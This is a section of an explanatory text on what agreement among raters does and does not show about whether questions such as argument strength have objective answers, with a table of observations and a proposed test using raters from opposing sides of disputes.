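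### What agreement and disagreement can show

How much people agree about a question doesn't show whether it has an objective answer. In 1990, thousands of people, including many with doctorates, wrote to the columnist Marilyn vos Savant to say she had got a probability puzzle about a game show wrong. She was right, as anyone can confirm by playing the game a few hundred times. Conversely, nearly everyone would rather eat honey than soap, but that may only mean that people have similar tastes.

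Agreement among raters is stronger evidence that a question has an objective answer when they would be unlikely to agree without one. Suppose five careful raters would agree 80% of the time if a question had an objective answer. If it had none, raters who had trained together might still agree 60% of the time, so their agreement would favour an objective answer by only 4 to 3. Raters who had never met might agree only 10% of the time, so their agreement would favour one by 8 to 1. These figures are invented, but they show why agreement within a small team that has discussed a rubric for hours can't be strong evidence that its criteria are objective.

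Some observations would help to decide between the different views, although each has another possible explanation:

| Observation | What it would favour | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People who reject a conclusion agree with its supporters about how strong the argument is | Strength has an answer that doesn't depend on the conclusion | They learned the same conventions |
| Raters agree once each reading is written out | The split was about meaning | The rewriting hinted at the expected answer |
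| Raters change their verdict after seeing a counterexample | There was an answer that they had missed | They deferred to a confident colleague |
| Raters split only between neighbouring levels, and often switch when asked again | The boundary is vague | They weren't paying attention |
| Well-informed raters keep giving opposite answers that match their other intuitions | The disagreement is faultless | One group shares a bias |
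| Scores change with a rule, while opinions of the argument stay the same | The rule creates the answer | The old rule described a real property badly |

LMCA raters with opposite views on a critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This would be surprising if strength scores only reflected agreement with the conclusion. But this was a single critique, and the raters had discussed their scores at length.

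Researchers could run a better test by recruiting people from both sides of several disputes, such as whether we have free will, and having them score many arguments without discussing them. If strength has an answer that doesn't depend on the conclusion, people on opposite sides should agree about as often as people on the same side. The scores partly reflect what raters already believed if agreement is much lower between the two sides. Researchers could run the same test on strict validity, where the drop in agreement should be smaller if validity is the more objective criterion.
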